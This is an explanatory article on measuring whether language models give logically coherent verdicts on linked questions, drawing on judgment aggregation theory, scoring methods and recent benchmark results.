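# Logical coherence of language model verdicts across related questions

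## What makes a set of verdicts coherent?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to answer questions in ordinary language. Some of these questions call for a verdict, such as whether a claim is true, a contract is binding, or an action is wrong. Many such questions are related, so a model can give answers that are each plausible but cannot all be true together. Someone who reads one answer at a time will not notice the conflict. Researchers who study the logical coherence of language models look for such conflicts, and can take their definitions from judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups decide on several logically connected propositions at once.

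### Eight patterns of answers

Take a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, and three propositions about it:

- p: The tenant broke the lease.
- q: The breach was serious.
- r: Eviction is justified.

A linking rule is a premise that connects the propositions, which the questioner either states in the question or takes for granted. Here the rule is that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. If a model answers yes or no to each of the three questions about p, q and r, eight patterns of answers are possible.

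| Pattern | p | q | r | Can all three answers be right, given the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | No: p and q together give r |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | No: r requires q |
| 4 | yes | no | no | Yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | No: r requires p |
| 6 | no | yes | no | Yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes | No: r requires both p and q |
| 8 | no | no | no | Yes |

Four of the eight patterns are coherent, one for each combination of answers to p and q, because the rule then determines r. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would therefore give a coherent pattern half the time.

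Pattern 6 is coherent only if q is about the conduct the landlord complains of, such as a dog barking all night, which may be serious whether or not the lease forbids it. Read literally, q presupposes p, because a breach has to happen before it can be serious. That presupposition amounts to a second linking rule, and under it only three patterns are coherent. Testers can easily overlook unstated rules like this when writing questions, and they will then misjudge which answers conflict.

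In patterns 3, 5 and 7, two of the answers contradict each other, because r cannot be true if p or q is false. In pattern 2, any two answers are compatible but all three together are not, so a test that compared answers only in pairs would miss the inconsistency. Logicians call such a set minimally inconsistent, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any member makes it consistent.

### The conditions

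The agenda is the list of propositions put to the model, each together with its negation. The tenant agenda is {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r, ¬r}, where ¬ means "not". A verdict is the model's answer (yes, no or undecided) when asked whether a proposition is true or acceptable. The judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that the verdicts commit the model to accepting. A yes to p adds p to the set, a no adds ¬p, and "undecided" adds neither. Pattern 2 gives the judgment set {p, q, ¬r}.

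Counting a no as acceptance of the negation is only one convention. Under the one in List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), a person who says no to a proposition has made no judgment about it until they say yes to its negation. The choice matters when a model answers no to both "Did the tenant break the lease?" and "Did the tenant keep to the lease?" Under List and Pettit's convention, the model has accepted neither the claim nor its negation and has left a gap. If a no counts as acceptance of the negation, the model has accepted both and contradicted itself. The second reading is more natural when "undecided" is a permitted answer, because the model could have used it to withhold a verdict.

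Four conditions on a judgment set do most of the work:

- It is weakly consistent if it never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- It is consistent if everything in it can be true together, given the linking rules.
- It is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation.
- It is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the ones it contains, given the linking rules.

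The term "weakly consistent" comes from *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007). List and Pettit call the weak condition simply "consistency", while *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) calls a set that meets it "complement-free". The condition is easy to meet. All eight patterns in the table meet it, including the four bad ones, because one answer per question can never put both p and ¬p in the set. A set can fail it only if the tester also asks about the negations or repeats a question.

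Full consistency depends on the linking rule. Without it, p, q and r are three unrelated sentences, and all eight patterns are logically consistent. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) makes this dependence explicit. It fixes one formula in advance, the "integrity constraint", and counts a set as consistent if it remains logically consistent when that formula is added.

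Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, treats a similar case differently by putting the rule itself on the agenda as another proposition to accept or reject. The tenant agenda then has sixteen complete patterns. If rejecting the rule means only that r and "p and q" differ in truth value, eight of the sixteen are consistent: the four that accept the rule and satisfy it, and the four that reject the rule and violate it. But someone who rejects a rule about eviction usually means that it is bad law, and bad law can still give the right result in a particular case. Dietrich and List note that, on this kind of stronger reading, denying an "if and only if" is compatible with any verdicts on its parts. All eight patterns of verdicts on p, q and r can then accompany rejection, which brings the number of consistent patterns to twelve. So a model that answers yes, yes, no has contradicted itself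 only if it also accepts the rule, and a test has to either state the rule as a premise or ask whether the model accepts it.

A judgment set that is consistent and complete is also closed. Suppose a model accepts p and q. If its judgment set is complete, it also accepts either r or ¬r. Since {p, q, ¬r} is inconsistent, a model with a consistent set must accept r. The same holds for any agenda. If the accepted propositions entail another proposition on the agenda and the set lacks it, completeness puts its negation in the set, which makes the set inconsistent. Dietrich and List prove a slightly stronger result, that a complete set is fully consistent if and only if it is weakly consistent and closed. This is why List and Pettit could use weak consistency. They also required closure, and the two conditions together exclude {p, q, ¬r}.

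If a model may also answer "undecided", its verdicts can be consistent without being closed or complete. The three questions then have 27 possible patterns of answers. Of these, 21 are consistent, ten are both consistent and closed, and the four from the table are complete as well. One of the ten is {¬p, ¬r}. The model denies the breach and denies that eviction is justified, and it may leave the seriousness of the conduct open. The set {p, q} is consistent but not closed, because the model has accepted everything that eviction requires but gives no verdict on eviction. Less obviously, {p, ¬r} is also consistent but not closed. If the tenant broke the lease and eviction is still not justified, the breach cannot have been serious, so a model that answers "undecided" about q has missed a consequence of its other two verdicts.

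The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected to requiring completeness, which he called a "strong and unnatural assumption" for individuals as much as for groups (Dietrich and List, 2006, *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*). The objection clearly applies to language models, because the prompt may contain nothing about how bad the breach was, and "undecided" is then the right answer. But an empty judgment set satisfies both consistency and closure, so a model that answered "undecided" to every question would meet both conditions and still be of no use to the landlord or the tenant. It seems best to record completeness alongside the other conditions without treating every gap as a fault.

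### From courts to language models

The theory began with judges. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, observed that appellate judges almost always sit in panels, and complained that theories of adjudication ignored this even though they dealt almost exclusively with appellate courts. Their standard illustration is a claim for breach of contract, which has the same structure as the tenant example. The defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. When three judges disagree, even if each reasons flawlessly, the court can get one result by voting on liability and the opposite result by voting on the two underlying issues. According to List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. Lawyers saw this as a problem of procedure, and Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the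 Many*, proposed that the judges settle it with a "metavote" on which method to use.

The philosopher Philip Pettit then extended the problem from courts to any group that decides connected questions. According to Mongin, Pettit also shifted the emphasis from the clash between two voting methods to the contradiction within the set of propositions the group accepts. This second change matters most for language models, because a set of propositions can be inconsistent whether a group of voters or a single model accepted it. In 2002, List and Pettit published a formal model and proved that no voting method satisfying a few modest conditions can always produce a coherent result.

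List and Pettit required consistency, completeness and closure both of each group member and of the group's output. They admitted that the demand on members was "a tough constraint that will not often be met in practice". This does not weaken their argument, because their theorem is negative. If even perfectly coherent members can produce an incoherent group, relaxing the demand on members will not solve the problem. A study of a single language model treats the model as one judge and tests the coherence that List and Pettit assumed, by checking whether the model's row of answers is one of the four coherent ones.

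List and Pettit also distinguished judgments from degrees of confidence. In their sense, a person either judges that the tenant broke the lease or does not, and cannot judge it to degree 0.7. Language models can give degrees of confidence as well as verdicts, and for degrees of confidence the axioms of probability replace consistency as the standard of coherence.

### Accuracy, rewording and repetition

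Coherence is different from accuracy, and a coherent set of verdicts is not by itself evidence that the answers are true. Suppose that the tenant did break the lease, that the breach was serious and that eviction is justified. A model that answers no to all three questions is wrong each time, yet its answers are coherent. Answering yes, yes and then no would be incoherent, even though two of the answers are right.

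If the linking rule holds, at least one verdict in an inconsistent set must be false. A tester can know this without knowing which verdict is false or anything about the tenant. For a question like "was the breach serious?", which has no agreed answer key, this may be the only error a tester can demonstrate. If the rule doesn't hold, for example because the law allows eviction for minor breaches, all three verdicts in pattern 3 (yes, no, yes) could be correct.

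People sometimes also use "consistency" to mean stability under rewording. "Did the tenant break the lease?" and "Did the tenant violate the terms of the tenancy agreement?" express the same proposition, or nearly, so a stable model answers them alike. A stable model can still be incoherent if it answers yes, yes, no in every wording. A model is unstable if its answers change from yes, yes, yes to no, no, no when the tester rephrases the questions, even though each set of answers is coherent. Negating a question differs from paraphrasing it because the answer should flip.

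A model is repeatable if it gives the same answer whenever it is asked the identical question. A model that produces pattern 2 on every run is perfectly repeatable but always incoherent. One that alternates between patterns 1 and 4 gives different verdicts on q and r from run to run, but no single run contains a contradiction. If a tester combines the verdict on q from one run with the verdict on r from another, the resulting row can be incoherent even though neither run was.

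### How a model produces a verdict

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because its answers are sampled. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is finished. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over possible answers, and each answer a user sees is one sample from that distribution. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3 when asked about the lease, about three users in ten will read that the tenant did nothing wrong.

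Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution from which a token is drawn. At temperature T, the software raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, "yes" stays at 0.7 when T = 1, rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, when T = 0.5, and falls to about 0.60 when T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and by convention "temperature zero" means always choosing that token. The answers then become almost perfectly repeatable, though small numerical differences between runs can still change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. The original probabilities do not change, so "no" still has a probability of 30 per cent even though it no longer appears in the answers.

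When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of a yes is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in yes. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces only one line of reasoning, which may not end in the most likely verdict. The tester therefore has to specify what "the model's verdict on p" means, for example a single sample or the answer that most samples give.

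The tester also has to choose between separate sessions and a joint session. In separate sessions, each question starts a new conversation, so the model has no access to its answers about the breach when it is asked about eviction. In a joint session, the tester asks all the questions in one conversation. The prompt then includes the earlier questions and answers, so the model's verdict on r is drawn from a distribution that depends on its verdicts on p and q.

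List and Pettit describe a human counterpart of the joint session. A political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, with the first two decisions on record. In separate sessions, the model has no record of its other verdicts, so it cannot adjust one to fit another. This is a harder test of whether the verdicts fit together, and arguably closer to how the public uses these systems, with different people asking different questions on different days.

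In a joint session, the order of the questions can matter. Dietrich and List studied groups that decide propositions one at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones, and they showed that the outcome can depend on the sequence. Something similar can happen in a conversation. A model that has just answered yes to p and q has strong reason to answer yes to r. But if r comes first and the model answers no, then agrees that the tenant broke the lease (p), it can stay consistent only by denying that the breach was serious (q). Both conversations would be coherent, but they would reach opposite verdicts on the eviction. Dietrich and List's groups are bound by their earlier decisions, whereas no rule forces a language model's later answers to fit its earlier ones.

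## How can a model's coherence be measured?

To measure coherence, a tester chooses an agenda, decides which linking rules apply, puts the questions to the model, translates the answers into logical formulas, checks whether the formulas can all be true together, and turns the results into a score. A mistake at any step can make a coherent model look incoherent or hide a real contradiction. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) took all of these steps in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, using 390 "case files". Each case file contains facts and rules, for instance about a meeting schedule or an access policy, and several connected questions.

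### Choosing questions that can conflict

A coherence test needs related questions, because verdicts on unrelated ones never contradict each other and every model would get a perfect score. *LogiConBench*, a benchmark that generates its statements automatically, builds a graph of logically related formulas and draws groups of two to five nearby ones. It keeps a group only if at least one pattern of true-or-false labels is consistent and at least one is not. Salla and colleagues wrote five to eight questions for each case file and made sure that the questions shared people, rooms or times.

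The type of conflict tested also matters. In their survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) sort tests by how many propositions they connect. Negation tests use one proposition and its denial, implication tests use two, and transitivity tests use three. They warn that training a model to do better on one type does not necessarily improve the others, so a good score on negation pairs is weak evidence that the model avoids three-way conflicts such as "yes, yes, no" in the tenant example.

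Testers can find more conflicts with a large agenda, but checking it piece by piece takes many checks. Twenty propositions contain 1,140 groups of three, and a hundred contain 161,700. Checking every group of three would still miss a conflict that arises only when four propositions are taken together. It is usually better to check the whole judgment set at once.

### Stating the linking rules or testing them

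The tester can write the linking rule into the prompt, which removes any doubt about what counts as a contradiction but also gives the model help that ordinary users rarely give. If the prompt says "eviction is justified exactly when the tenant broke the lease and the breach was serious", the model only has to apply the rule, not come up with the connection itself.

Alternatively, the tester can include the rule among the propositions to be judged, as Mongin does. A model that accepts the rule and answers yes, yes, no to the other three questions could then restore consistency by reversing any one of its four answers, including its acceptance of the rule.

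Testers often mistake a loose generalisation for a strict rule. Cheng and colleagues report that Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" The last answer is false, but it contradicts the other two only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird has them, and most people would read it as a remark about birds in general. A tester who reused the template with penguins and flying would count three sensible answers as a contradiction (a penguin is a bird, birds fly, penguins don't fly).

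The rules may also conflict among themselves, in which case every judgment set fails the consistency check, whatever the model answers. Running the check on the rules alone, before adding any verdicts, detects such conflicts.

### Putting the questions

Salla and colleagues asked questions in isolation (separate sessions), with only the case file in the prompt, and in sequence (a joint session), with the earlier questions and answers included. Researchers should state which method they used when they report results.

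Sampling settings also affect the result. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, distinguish tests that vary the prompt from tests that draw several outputs from the same prompt. They point out that a high temperature can inflate the measured inconsistency by making a model pick tokens it normally wouldn't. Salla and colleagues set the temperature to zero for most of their runs, so those runs leave out other answers users might get at ordinary settings.

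### What a "no" commits the model to

A no to both p and ¬p is a contradiction under one of the conventions described earlier and a gap under the other. A tester can avoid having to choose between them by asking about both forms and building the judgment set from the yes answers alone:

| Answer to p | Answer to ¬p | Judgment set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | {p} | Accepts p |
| no | yes | {¬p} | Accepts ¬p |
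| yes | yes | {p, ¬p} | Contradiction |
| no | no | {} | Gap |

Asking about both p and ¬p for part of the agenda also shows what the model means by "no". If it nearly always answers yes to ¬p when it answers no to p, its "no" means that p is false, and the tester can ask only one form of each remaining question. If it frequently answers no to both, this suggests that its "no" often means only that it doesn't accept the claim, at least if "undecided" was not a permitted answer.

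As Cheng and colleagues define it, a common score called negation consistency requires a model to accept exactly one of p and ¬p, which combines consistency with completeness. A model that accepts both gets the same mark as one that accepts neither, although only the first has certainly contradicted itself.

Negative questions can also make coherence harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues cite a version of Llama 2 that answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" The model may have contradicted itself, but English speakers also answer negative questions inconsistently, and "yes" to the second question could mean either that an albatross is an organism or that it isn't. Asking the model to mark the statement "An albatross is not an organism" as true or false leaves less room for misunderstanding.

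### Undecided answers, hedges and refusals

Salla and colleagues allowed three labels. "Entailed" commits the model to the queried statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" commits it to neither. A model that always answers "unknown" is perfectly consistent, so anyone reporting a consistency score also has to report coverage, the share of questions that get an answer other than "unknown". When Salla and colleagues compared ways of reducing contradictions, they instead reported the share of "unknown" answers, which stayed at roughly 16 to 19 per cent while consistency rose.

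Salla and colleagues' benchmark gives every question a correct label, which can be "unknown", so they could also score whether a model abstained on the right questions. Without an answer key, a tester can report coverage but cannot tell how high it should be.

In this benchmark, "unknown" means that the premises neither prove nor refute the statement. This is stronger than "undecided" because it is a claim that can be wrong. Suppose the tenant's file states the linking rule, and a model labels p and q "entailed" and r "unknown". Taken literally, the three labels cannot all be correct, because if the file entails p and q, it also entails r. The consistency check does not detect this mistake, because "unknown" adds no formula to test. Only a score for deductive closure does.

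Testers need a rule for scoring hedged answers, because counting "probably" as yes and "probably not" as no can create a contradiction that wasn't in the original answers. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent chance to the tenant having broken the lease and a 70 per cent chance to the conduct having been serious, and treats the two as independent. The chance of both is 49 per cent. When asked about each claim and then about both together, the model could reasonably answer "probably", "probably" and "probably not", but these would be scored as yes, yes and no, which is contradictory. The tester can ask for a flat verdict, count hedges as undecided, or collect probabilities and test those.

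A refusal such as "I can't give legal advice" expresses no view about the lease, so it counts as a gap in coverage. Counting refusals separately from "undecided" answers helps, because a refusal may have nothing to do with the evidence. Testers also disagree about how to score answers that their software cannot read. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which scores agreement between answers to variants of a question, counts unreadable answers against the model. Salla and colleagues record them as "unknown", which can never cause a contradiction and so does not lower the model's score.

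### Translating answers and checking them

The consistency check itself is mechanical. A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds an assignment of true and false that makes it true or establishes that none exists. For "yes, yes, no", the tester joins the linking rule and the three commitments:

(r ↔ (p ∧ q)) ∧ p ∧ q ∧ ¬r

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". No assignment makes this formula true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Many solvers can also return an "unsat core", a group of commitments that conflict under the rules. Here the core contains all three commitments. Salla and colleagues used an ordinary satisfiability solver for the purely logical cases and one extended to handle arithmetic for cases about times and capacities.

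The solver does not make the kinds of mistakes the model makes, but it can only check the formulas it receives. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the premise is "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and the question is whether Harry, who read *Walden*, gained knowledge. A literal translation leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, so the solver cannot derive the conclusion. In a coherence test, the same omission would hide the contradiction if a model accepted the premise and that Harry read *Walden* but denied that he gained knowledge.

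Language models often translate the problems into a formal language themselves, and their translations can vary from run to run. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports an experiment with three runs on each of 203 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles in ordinary English. GPT-5 gave the same prediction in all three runs on 93.6 per cent of the problems in the baseline condition, but on only 71.9 per cent when it translated the problem in one stage and worked on the proof in another. The paper attributes the drop to the translation stage, where the same English premise often became a claim about "some" things in one run and "all" things in another.

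Salla and colleagues had the model extract the commitment from its own answer, and two annotators checked a sample of the results. The reported accuracy was 91 to 95 per cent, depending on the subject, but the paper describes 25 cases per subject and then gives counts out of 40, so these figures are approximate. An accuracy of 93 per cent is still a problem for a score that depends on whole sets. If that is the accuracy for each answer and the errors are independent, only 0.93⁵, or about 70 per cent, of five-question sets contain no extraction error.

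Most of the errors that Salla and colleagues describe were stray variables or missing parts of formulas, and these probably hide more contradictions than they create. The researchers call it conservative to convert failed extractions to "unknown", but this favours the model, because dropping a commitment can only make the rest easier to reconcile. Extraction is unnecessary for an agenda like the tenant's, because the tester can write the formula for each question in advance and look up what yes and no stand for. The only remaining source of error is then misreading a one-word answer.

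### Scoring the judgment sets

Suppose that the tester has a judgment set J for each of N sets of questions. Five scores summarise the results:

- Set-consistency rate = consistent judgment sets ÷ N.
- Coverage = questions that received a yes or no ÷ questions asked.
- Revision cost of J = number of propositions in J − number in the largest consistent subset of J.
- Contradiction density = steps at which a consistent set becomes inconsistent ÷ all steps, when the tester adds answers one at a time.
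- Closure violation rate = inferences whose premises are in J but whose conclusion is not ÷ inferences whose premises are in J.

To compute the closure score, the tester has to list the inferences in advance. The tenant agenda has seven: from p and q to r; from r to p; from r to q; from ¬p to ¬r; from ¬q to ¬r; from p and ¬r to ¬q; and from q and ¬r to ¬p. Scoring the listed inferences separately avoids a problem in classical logic, where every proposition follows from an inconsistent set.

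The table applies the scores to single judgment sets, with the answers added in the order p, q, r.

| Verdicts on p, q, r | Consistent? | Coverage | Revision cost | Contradiction density | Closure violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | Yes | 3/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| yes, yes, no | No | 3/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 of 3 |
| yes, no, yes | No | 3/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 of 3 |
| no, no, yes | No | 3/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 4 of 4 |
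| yes, yes, undecided | Yes | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| all undecided | Yes | 0/3 | 0 | 0 | None apply |

In ten disputes of this kind, a model might answer yes, yes, yes six times; yes, yes, no twice; yes, yes, undecided once; and undecided throughout once. Its set-consistency rate is 8/10, or 80 per cent, and its coverage is 26/30, or 87 per cent. The average revision cost is 0.2 and the contradiction density is 2/30, or about 0.07. The model violates seven of the 25 inferences that apply, so its closure violation rate is 28 per cent. The 80 per cent overstates the model's coherence because two of the eight "consistent" disputes include no verdict on the eviction.

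Revision cost is 1 for all four inconsistent patterns in the tenant example, because changing a single verdict always repairs them. Changing any one verdict in "yes, yes, no" makes it consistent, so the tester can't tell from the score which verdict was wrong. The score is more informative on larger agendas. If the tester also asks about the three negations and the model says yes to all six questions, at least three verdicts must change.

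Once a judgment set becomes inconsistent, adding more verdicts cannot make it consistent again, so contradiction density counts at most one step per set, the one that made it inconsistent. If all sets have n questions, the density is therefore the share of inconsistent sets divided by n. It is a separate measurement only when a method repairs the set after each contradiction and the questioning continues, as in the repair method that Salla and colleagues tested.

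Another measure, for questions asked in sequence, is prefix consistency, the share of steps at which all the model's answers so far are consistent with each other. This score depends on the order of the questions. For example, if a yes to r conflicts with a no to either p or q, a model that answers no to p, no to q and then yes to r scores two thirds. If the tester asks about r first, the same answers conflict at the second step and the score falls to one third.

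Cheng and colleagues describe an established version of the closure violation rate. Testers list rules of the form "anything that is an A is a B", count those whose first part the model affirms, and calculate the share whose second part it denies. The result depends on which inferences are on the list. If the tester counted only the inference from p and q to r in the ten disputes, the violation rate would be three out of nine, or 33 per cent, instead of 28 per cent. A rate that counts only denials would also miss the dispute in which the model left r undecided.

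### How much comes from judgment aggregation?

These scores correspond to conditions in judgment aggregation but did not come from that field. The set-consistency rate measures consistency, coverage measures completeness, and the closure violation rate measures deductive closure. Salla and colleagues trace revision cost to belief revision, a theory of how to change one's beliefs as little as possible when they conflict.

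Revision cost has a close counterpart in judgment aggregation, the Hamming distance. Lang and colleagues define this distance between two complete and consistent judgment sets as the number of issues on which they disagree. If one extends the definition to inconsistent sets, the revision cost of a complete set is its Hamming distance from the nearest complete and consistent one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, distance-based procedures came to judgment aggregation from belief merging, a field that combines several bodies of information into one.

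At least one study explicitly applies judgment aggregation to language models. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) examines whether a model trained on many consistent views can end up with an inconsistent one, as a court of individually consistent judges can. The researchers trained small models on texts by simulated authors, each with a consistent view about how to rank a set of objects. The texts used an artificial language in which every sentence ranks one object above or below another. The researchers then measured each trained model's confidence in such sentences.

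Because the models gave degrees of confidence, Betz and Richardson used a graded score. They took three sentences that cannot all be true and ordered the model's confidence in them from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃. Coherence required x₁ + x₂ to be at most 1, and any excess was the degree of violation. Confidences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 meet this constraint, while 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 violate it by 0.2. They reported how often violations occurred and their average size, which distinguishes a slight excess from full confidence in all three sentences.

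The constraint comes from fuzzy logic and is stricter than the axioms of probability. If three sentences cannot all be true, their probabilities can add up to at most 2, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 add up to exactly 2. The score therefore treats some degrees of confidence as incoherent even though a probabilist would accept them. It also does not measure yes-or-no verdicts, so it cannot replace the set-consistency rate.

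### What would random answers score?

A set-consistency rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate that guessing would achieve. The coin-tossing model would score 50 per cent on the tenant agenda however many premises the conclusion had, because exactly one of the two answers to the conclusion fits each combination of answers to the premises. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes the general case, in which any number of independent premises determine the answer to one conclusion.

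Other agendas have very different chance rates. Rankings are a useful comparison because a set of pairwise comparisons is also an agenda, as Lang and colleagues show. Its linking rule is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

| Agenda | Possible patterns | Consistent patterns | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim that implies another | 4 | 3 | 75% |
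| Tenant example, yes or no | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Tenant example, with "undecided" allowed | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Pairwise comparisons of three items | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Pairwise comparisons of four items | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| Pairwise comparisons of five items | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |

A rate of 70 per cent would thus be worse than guessing for three items but much better than guessing for five. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) handles a similar problem by rescaling every test so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The usual formula is (observed rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate). A rate of 80 per cent becomes 0.6 on the tenant agenda but only 0.2 on comparisons of three items.

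A fair coin can be the wrong baseline, because models may be biased towards one answer. If a model answered yes to each tenant question 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, its answers would be consistent in 58 per cent of cases. If it answered yes only 20 per cent of the time, the figure would rise to 78 per cent, because "no, no, no" is consistent and would be a very common result. A model that always answers yes scores 100 per cent. Asking about negations exposes such a model, because it will answer yes to both a claim and its denial. Another safeguard is to shuffle the model's answers between disputes, so that the verdict on one tenant's breach is grouped with the verdict on another's eviction, and to use the consistency rate of the shuffled sets as the baseline.

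### Does the score only reflect accuracy?

Models that answer more questions correctly will also contradict themselves less, because correct answers never conflict when the rules linking the questions are true. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all n questions in a set right with probability aⁿ. At 95 per cent accuracy, that probability is 77 per cent for five questions and 60 per cent for ten. A benchmark that counts a set as consistent only when every answer is correct may therefore measure little more than accuracy on individual questions.

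The set-consistency rate should be higher than aⁿ, because some sets that contain wrong answers are still consistent. The difference depends on what the correct answers are. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and independent errors gets all three tenant questions right 73 per cent of the time. If the correct verdicts are yes, yes, yes, its answers are consistent 75 per cent of the time. The rate is 83 per cent if they are yes, no, no, and 89 per cent if they are no, no, no. It is highest in the last case because a mistaken yes to p or q alone leaves the set consistent.

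Coherence scores are informative because a model's errors are rarely independent. Suppose again that yes, yes, yes is correct and that the model is right on each question in 90 per cent of disputes. If it never makes two mistakes in the same dispute, 30 per cent of its judgment sets contain exactly one mistake. Those sets are all inconsistent, so its set-consistency rate is 70 per cent. If its mistakes on all three questions fall in the same disputes, it answers no, no, no in those disputes and is consistent every time. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the second model behaves as if its verdicts depended on one another.

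Published figures do not always show whether a model is more consistent than it would be if its errors were independent. In Salla and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 got 80 per cent of questions right when it answered directly, and sets averaged about five questions. With independent errors, about 33 per cent of sets would be entirely correct. The model's set-consistency rate was 56 per cent, but sets containing wrong answers can also be consistent. Without knowing how often that would happen by chance on those questions, a reader cannot tell whether 56 per cent is better or worse than independent errors would produce.

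### Other things called "consistency"

Published scores are hard to compare partly because, as Novikova and colleagues found, researchers have no agreed definition of consistency and some studies never define it. *BrainBench* (2026) defines it as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all of ten runs. This measure combines accuracy with repeatability and involves no linking rules, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would count as inconsistent on that question. The paper gives the example of a model with 80 per cent accuracy and 50 per cent consistency. If every answer had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the model would answer only 11 per cent of questions correctly all ten times, so it must be more reliable on some questions than on others.

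*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures agreement between answers to paraphrases of one question. One of its labelling schemes sorts answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining, so two different wrong answers would count as agreement. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* also compares variants of a question, using the score 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of variants and H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The formula suits multiple-choice questions, where every variant could get a different answer. On a yes-or-no question with four variants, even an equal split would score 0.5.

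Some tests come closer to measuring coherence in the sense of judgment aggregation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "family consistency" across a question and its reformulations, some of which change the logical form and some only the grammar. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) tests whether a model's pairwise comparisons obey logical constraints such as transitivity, and uses methods for combining rankings to clean up training data. *LogiConBench*, by contrast, mostly tests whether a model can recognise a contradiction put in front of it. The model has to decide whether the true-or-false labels on a set of statements conflict, or list every pattern of labels that doesn't conflict. A model could do this well and still contradict itself when it answers related questions in separate sessions.

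The term "self-consistency" is especially confusing because it has several meanings. It can mean the absence of contradictions between a model's answers, as in some of the work that Cheng and colleagues survey, or the stability of a model's explanations across similar inputs, which is one of the uses Novikova and colleagues record. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* uses it to mean that a model's judgments as an evaluator agree with what it generated. It is also a popular technique that samples many answers to a question and keeps the most common one. The technique treats each question separately, so a model can use it on every question and still produce an inconsistent judgment set.

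## How often do models contradict themselves on questions of logic and fact?

Models released in 2025 and 2026 still contradict themselves on linked questions of logic and fact. Published failure rates range from about 3 per cent of question sets to well over half, depending on the model, the type of logical link, the prompt and the scoring rule.

Early tests used short inferences about everyday facts, like the magpie example. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) reported that Macaw made the same mistake about sparrows and feet. BeliefBank, a 2021 data set of similar questions, is now easy for the best models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95 per cent on it and on other older data sets, according to *LogiConBench*.

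### The main results

ConsistencyBench, the benchmark in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, contains 1,904 questions in 493 sets of about four logically linked questions. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it accepts "if A then B" but rejects the logically equivalent "if not B then not A", or if it accepts every step of a chain of reasoning but rejects the conclusion. The paper covers eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 did best, answering 83.0 per cent of individual questions correctly, but only 46.7 per cent of its sets were consistent. Across all the models, consistency was 36 to 57 percentage points lower than accuracy.

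GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, yet oddly it did better than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Something other than reasoning ability may be lowering the scores, such as ambiguous questions or the way the test treats undecided answers.

ECF-Bench, from *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*, measures violations of deductive closure. Each of its 3,200 test suites has premises and a conclusion that follows from them, which the model judges in separate queries. The model fails if it affirms the premises but denies the conclusion. The seven models tested failed 17 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the length and logical structure of the inference.

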